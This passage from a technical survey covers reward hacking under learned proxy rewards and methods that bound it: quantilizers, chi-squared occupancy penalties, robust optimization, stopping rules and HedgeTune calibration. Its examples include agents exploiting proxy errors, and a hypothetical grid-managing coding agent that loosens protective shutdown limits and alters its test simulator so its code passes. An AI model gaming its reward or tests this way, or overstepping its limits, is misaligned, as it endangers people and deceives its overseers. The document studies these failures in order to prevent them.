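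Missing information can't fully explain the failure, because replacing the question with a placeholder did little harm. In the answer-only test, the answer also appeared where the user's message normally goes. This change in format may have caused the failure, which an accuracy test in the usual format would not have detected.

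## Safety guarantees when optimization is limited

Developers test a proxy on behavior that is common before optimization, but optimization changes which behavior is common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low average error on the training data therefore does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one.

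The danger arises when some bad policy uses only actions that are rare in the training data. Suppose a delivery robot's training data contain 1,000 trips. On 999 of them, the robot stays on roads, where the learned reward equals the true reward and the best road earns 0.9. On the other trip, it crosses a railway line, which has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The average error is 0.001, but a robot that maximizes the learned reward crosses the railway every time and earns 0.9 less true reward per trip than it would on the best road.

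Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a bad policy's actions make up less than a fraction ε of the training data. A learned reward that gives those actions a score of 1 and is exactly right about everything else has an average error below ε, yet no policy scores higher under it than the bad one.

A low average error is enough to keep regret low if the data cover every action well. If the average error is ε and each possible action makes up at least a share *p* of the data, the error on any one action is at most ε/p, so regret in a one-step task is at most 2ε/p. For the robot, *p* is 0.001, so an average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1 on a single trip. The average error would have to fall to 0.00001 to guarantee regret of at most 0.02.

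Limiting the policy is often easier than reducing the error that far. If no action may become more than *c* times as common as in the data, the policy's average error is at most cε. With *c* = 20, the robot crosses the railway on at most 2% of its trips.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer enforces such a cap. If it picks from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's responses, no response becomes more than 1/q times as common as before. So if a harm has an expected size of *C* under the base policy, its expected size under the quantilizer is at most

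C/q.

The bound holds for any harm that is never negative, including one the proxy doesn't measure at all. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for systems whose objective leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her research institute, MIRI, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the base policy would cause a crash once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would cause one at most once in 1,000.

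Best-of-*n* has a cap of *n*, but a quantilizer with the same cap gets higher proxy scores on average. With a cap of 20, the quantilizer's responses average the 97.5th percentile of the proxy, compared with about the 95th for best-of-20.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related bound for an agent that sees false rewards in some states and chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of them are corrupt. Even if those five are truly worth 0, the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. An agent that instead goes to the state with the highest observed reward may pick a corrupt one and get nothing. The bound can be much weaker when the agent can't stay in the state it picks, because it then spends much of its time traveling between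 good states.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how good the base policy is. For example, the bottom-on-top proxy puts the worst 1% of responses first and ranks the rest correctly. With *q* = 1%, a quantilizer returns only those worst responses, and the bound allows this because 1% divided by 1% is 100%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. A developer who can't estimate *C* doesn't know which *q* is safe.

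Even slight optimization does harm if the proxy is wrong about common behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same five responses. Proxy A overrates two rare, bad responses, and proxy B mainly overrates a response that is already common. The largest overestimate is 0.9 for both proxies. As optimization increases, the expected true reward with proxy A rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while with proxy B it falls from the start.

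### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking rules out proxies like B because it requires a positive correlation *r* between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. This condition is much weaker than unhackability, so Laidlaw and colleagues also limit how far the policy moves from the base policy.

They measure the distance by the chi-squared divergence between visit counts. Let μ₀ and μ be the base policy's and the new policy's discounted visit counts for each state and action, scaled to add up to 1. Then

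χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

Dividing by μ₀ makes it expensive to visit places where the base policy rarely goes. Let *G* be the gain in expected proxy reward over the base policy and *T* the gain in expected true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then

T ≥ [G − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can change the average of a quantity with variance *v* by at most √(vχ²). So G − rT is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

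In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the proxy overrates the rare response C but still has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward under the base policy. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.47 nats has a χ² of 0.78 and a proxy gain of 0.88 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.82, up from 0.74 under the base policy. The actual value is 0.86. For the policy that always gives response C, χ² is 49. The proxy gain is only 1.25 standard deviations and the penalty is 3.3, so the bound guarantees no improvement, and the true reward drops to 0.40.

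This guarantee depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Raising C's proxy reward from 0.64 to 5 lowers the correlation from 0.88 to −0.21 without changing the ranking, since C already came first. If a proxy ranks every response correctly and neither reward is constant, the correlation is positive, but it can be close to zero. Changing only the unit and zero point of either reward doesn't affect the correlation, so the guarantee is meaningful on an interval scale.

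### Why chi-squared divergence, and why visit counts

The usual penalty in RLHF differs in two ways, because it uses KL divergence and compares the probabilities of actions.

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more common a behavior becomes, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, that adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, measured in nats, but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. This is why a KL penalty can fail when the proxy has heavy-tailed errors.

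Comparing a policy's actions with the base policy's can miss large differences in the states they reach. Suppose a policy differs from the base policy in 1% of its actions, and each different action does no immediate harm but leads to a state the policy can't leave. After 500 steps, the policy has a 99% chance of being in that state. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving slightly less insulin at each step kept a policy's actions close to the base policy's but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a general lower bound on true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing the states reached.

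They tested the penalties in five settings. The traffic simulation is the one in which cars learned to block on-ramps. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and in the diabetes simulation it puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. A simulated gardening robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplies the true reward and a small one the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs:

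| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, visit counts | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Gardening | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

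Every policy did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the chi-squared penalty on visit counts. In the diabetes simulation, most of the improvement came from using visit counts, since KL divergence between visit counts did almost as well as chi-squared divergence (−48.9). Chi-squared divergence mattered more in the gardening task, where KL divergence between visit counts reached only 6.86.

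These figures are for each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer usually can't do that. The theory suggests a strength based on *r*, but measuring *r* also requires some true rewards. The bound can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't above zero for any policy. The bound also can't certify an improvement that requires behavior the base policy never shows.

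### Training against every correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the true reward as unknown and train the policy for the worst case. Their method considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is *r* under the base policy, finds the one that gives the current policy the lowest return, and adjusts the policy to raise that return.

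The worst case has a formula. The true reward, in standard units, is *r* times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1 − r². An adversary can choose only the second part. The proxy gain *G* already accounts for some of the distance the policy has moved, and the adversary can exploit only the rest, so

T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

This bound is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues', and in the example with responses A, B and C it equals the actual gain in true reward, 0.86. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, when *G* is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The new bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it doesn't certify any additional policies as safe.

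In experiments on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the earlier method's against worst-case rewards and about as well on the true reward. The first result is partly expected because their method maximizes worst-case reward. In a broader test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Their policies had higher average rewards and less variation at most correlations.

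Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, the earlier method undertrained the neural network it uses to estimate visit counts, which learns to tell the two policies apart. As a result, policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the network longer made these visits much rarer.

A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This assumption makes the worst case less extreme and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. The second version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training. Both versions still require choosing *r*, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

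### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues' threshold for stopping is sin θ times the proxy's fastest possible rate of gain, where θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and true rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' condition for a positive bound has nearly the same form. It also compares a gain per unit of distance with a sine, because √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is *r*. The main difference is that chi-squared divergence counts the same change as a larger distance when the behavior is rare.

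On a path of steepest ascent, the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. Karwowski and colleagues stop as soon as the proxy would rise more slowly than the threshold on the next stretch. No true reward within the angle θ of the proxy can fall before that point, but at least one would fall if optimization continued. The policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path.

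In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall, whereas falls occurred in about a fifth of cases without it. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. The rule stops optimization when any possible true reward would start to fall, even if most others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

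For the cleaning robot with limited time, where θ is 39 degrees, the rule stops optimization once the robot is never idle, just before the true reward starts to fall. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have missed the last third of the possible gain, from 1.67 to 2.

Staying above the base policy is easier than staying at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues' theorem applies to any two policies, including the first and last on the robot's path. Between them, the proxy rises at 87% of the fastest possible rate, which is above the threshold of 63%. Full optimization is therefore guaranteed to beat the base policy for every true reward within 39 degrees of the proxy, although it may end below the peak.

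These guarantees depend on θ, which developers can estimate from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the rule may stop too late and do no better than unrestrained optimization.

### Tuning selection with some true rewards

Developers who can measure the true reward on a sample of responses can look for the peak directly. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune does this for best-of-n and similar methods:

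1. Collect the proxy and true rewards of a sample of the base policy's responses.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile, which gives an estimate of the calibration curve Q(u).
3. Find the amount of selection at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero.

For best-of-n, the last step means solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

and rounding *n* to a whole number. For soft best-of-n with a fixed *n*, the algorithm instead finds the λ at which the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance under the selected responses. HedgeTune uses only the proxy's ranks, but it needs the sizes of the true rewards because it compares averages.

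For the bottom-on-top proxy, the equation has a solution at *n* = 9.46, which rounds to the correct answer of 9. It has another near *n* = 900, where the true reward is lowest, so a developer should check that a solution is a peak.

They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which generates one more response than a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then returns the response with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same expected proxy reward. Changing μ can therefore approximate KL-regularized training at different strengths without retraining the model.

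In a test with trained reward models, the language model Pythia wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards. The proxies were small models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, and some of them were trained with 25% of the labels wrong. Where overoptimization occurred, tuning found a setting at or near the peak in true reward. Where the proxy was harmful from the start, the best setting was no selection.

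The true rewards in such a test could come from an AI judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, as Khalaf and colleagues suggest. Calibration is needed only once, but it must include the responses that selection will favor. With 100 responses drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the proxy's top 1%. If that happened with the bottom-on-top proxy, the sample would show a curve that only rises, and the developer would see no reason to limit *n*. Measuring extra responses near the top would help, but it would not catch every failure. *Embedded Agency* points out that a system may start manipulating its proxy only once optimization is powerful enough.

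### When unlimited optimization ends in catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed proxy must convey about the true reward to be safe for an extremely capable optimizer. Their optimizer knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a reward that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two baselines:

- **An uninformed policy** contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with random controls falls over and does little good or harm.
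- **An uninformed reward** contains no such information either, but a fully capable system maximizes it. The system may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

They assume that the second baseline is much worse than the first, and define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold *V* that lies between the two baselines. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a huge blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this.

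Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ D/p.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest average. *D* is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first with probability *V* of heads and the second with probability *m* + *s*/2, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward obtained by optimizing an uninformed reward.

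We divide by *p* because the designer must specify the proxy before knowing which outcomes are attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the optimizer will probably have to go about a million places down the proxy's ranking to find one. The proxy is then safe only if most of its top million outcomes are good.

Suppose *V* is 0.5 and *m* + *s*/2 is 0.01, which makes *D* about 2.3 bits:

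| Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Minimum information in the proxy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |

A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the third row requires at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks need far more, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy would need millions or billions of outcomes. *D* can be that large only if almost every possible outcome is bad. This is plausible if an outcome is a complete log of everything the system will observe, since nearly all possible logs are gibberish.

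But the theorem doesn't account for proxies that rule out gibberish with a short rule. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and those within a group have the same reward. The same formula holds, with *p* as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* can stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a group is broad enough that some member of it is usually attainable, the requirement drops to a few bits, as in the first row. Whether the theorem predicts catastrophe therefore depends on how well a proxy generalizes, and neither version establishes how well real proxies do.

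The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable has nothing to do with how good it is. In practice, designers choose tasks and tools partly to make good outcomes attainable and bad ones difficult. A reward model built on a pretrained language model can also draw on what people have written about their preferences, as well as on comparisons.

A companion theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The optimization starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and, under a KL penalty, shifts probability toward those with a high expected proxy reward. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, optimized at the right strength, does better than every uninformed policy. The theorem otherwise requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies sometimes differ in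 true value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. Making η small enough brings the proxy's information about the true reward as close to zero as desired. When optimization starts, the expected true reward rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so some small amount of optimization increases the expected true reward.

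The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, with errors unrelated to the true reward. Optimizing a proxy whose errors favor common bad behavior can do harm from the start. The theorem also does not give the best amount of optimization or the size of the gain, which shrinks with η.

Both theorems concern a proxy that stays fixed while the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the system works, for example by having the system ask people about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then need to judge only the outcomes that turn out to be attainable, instead of ranking millions of outcomes in advance. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe and whether a system that stops learning before deployment would still behave as if it were maximizing a fixed reward.
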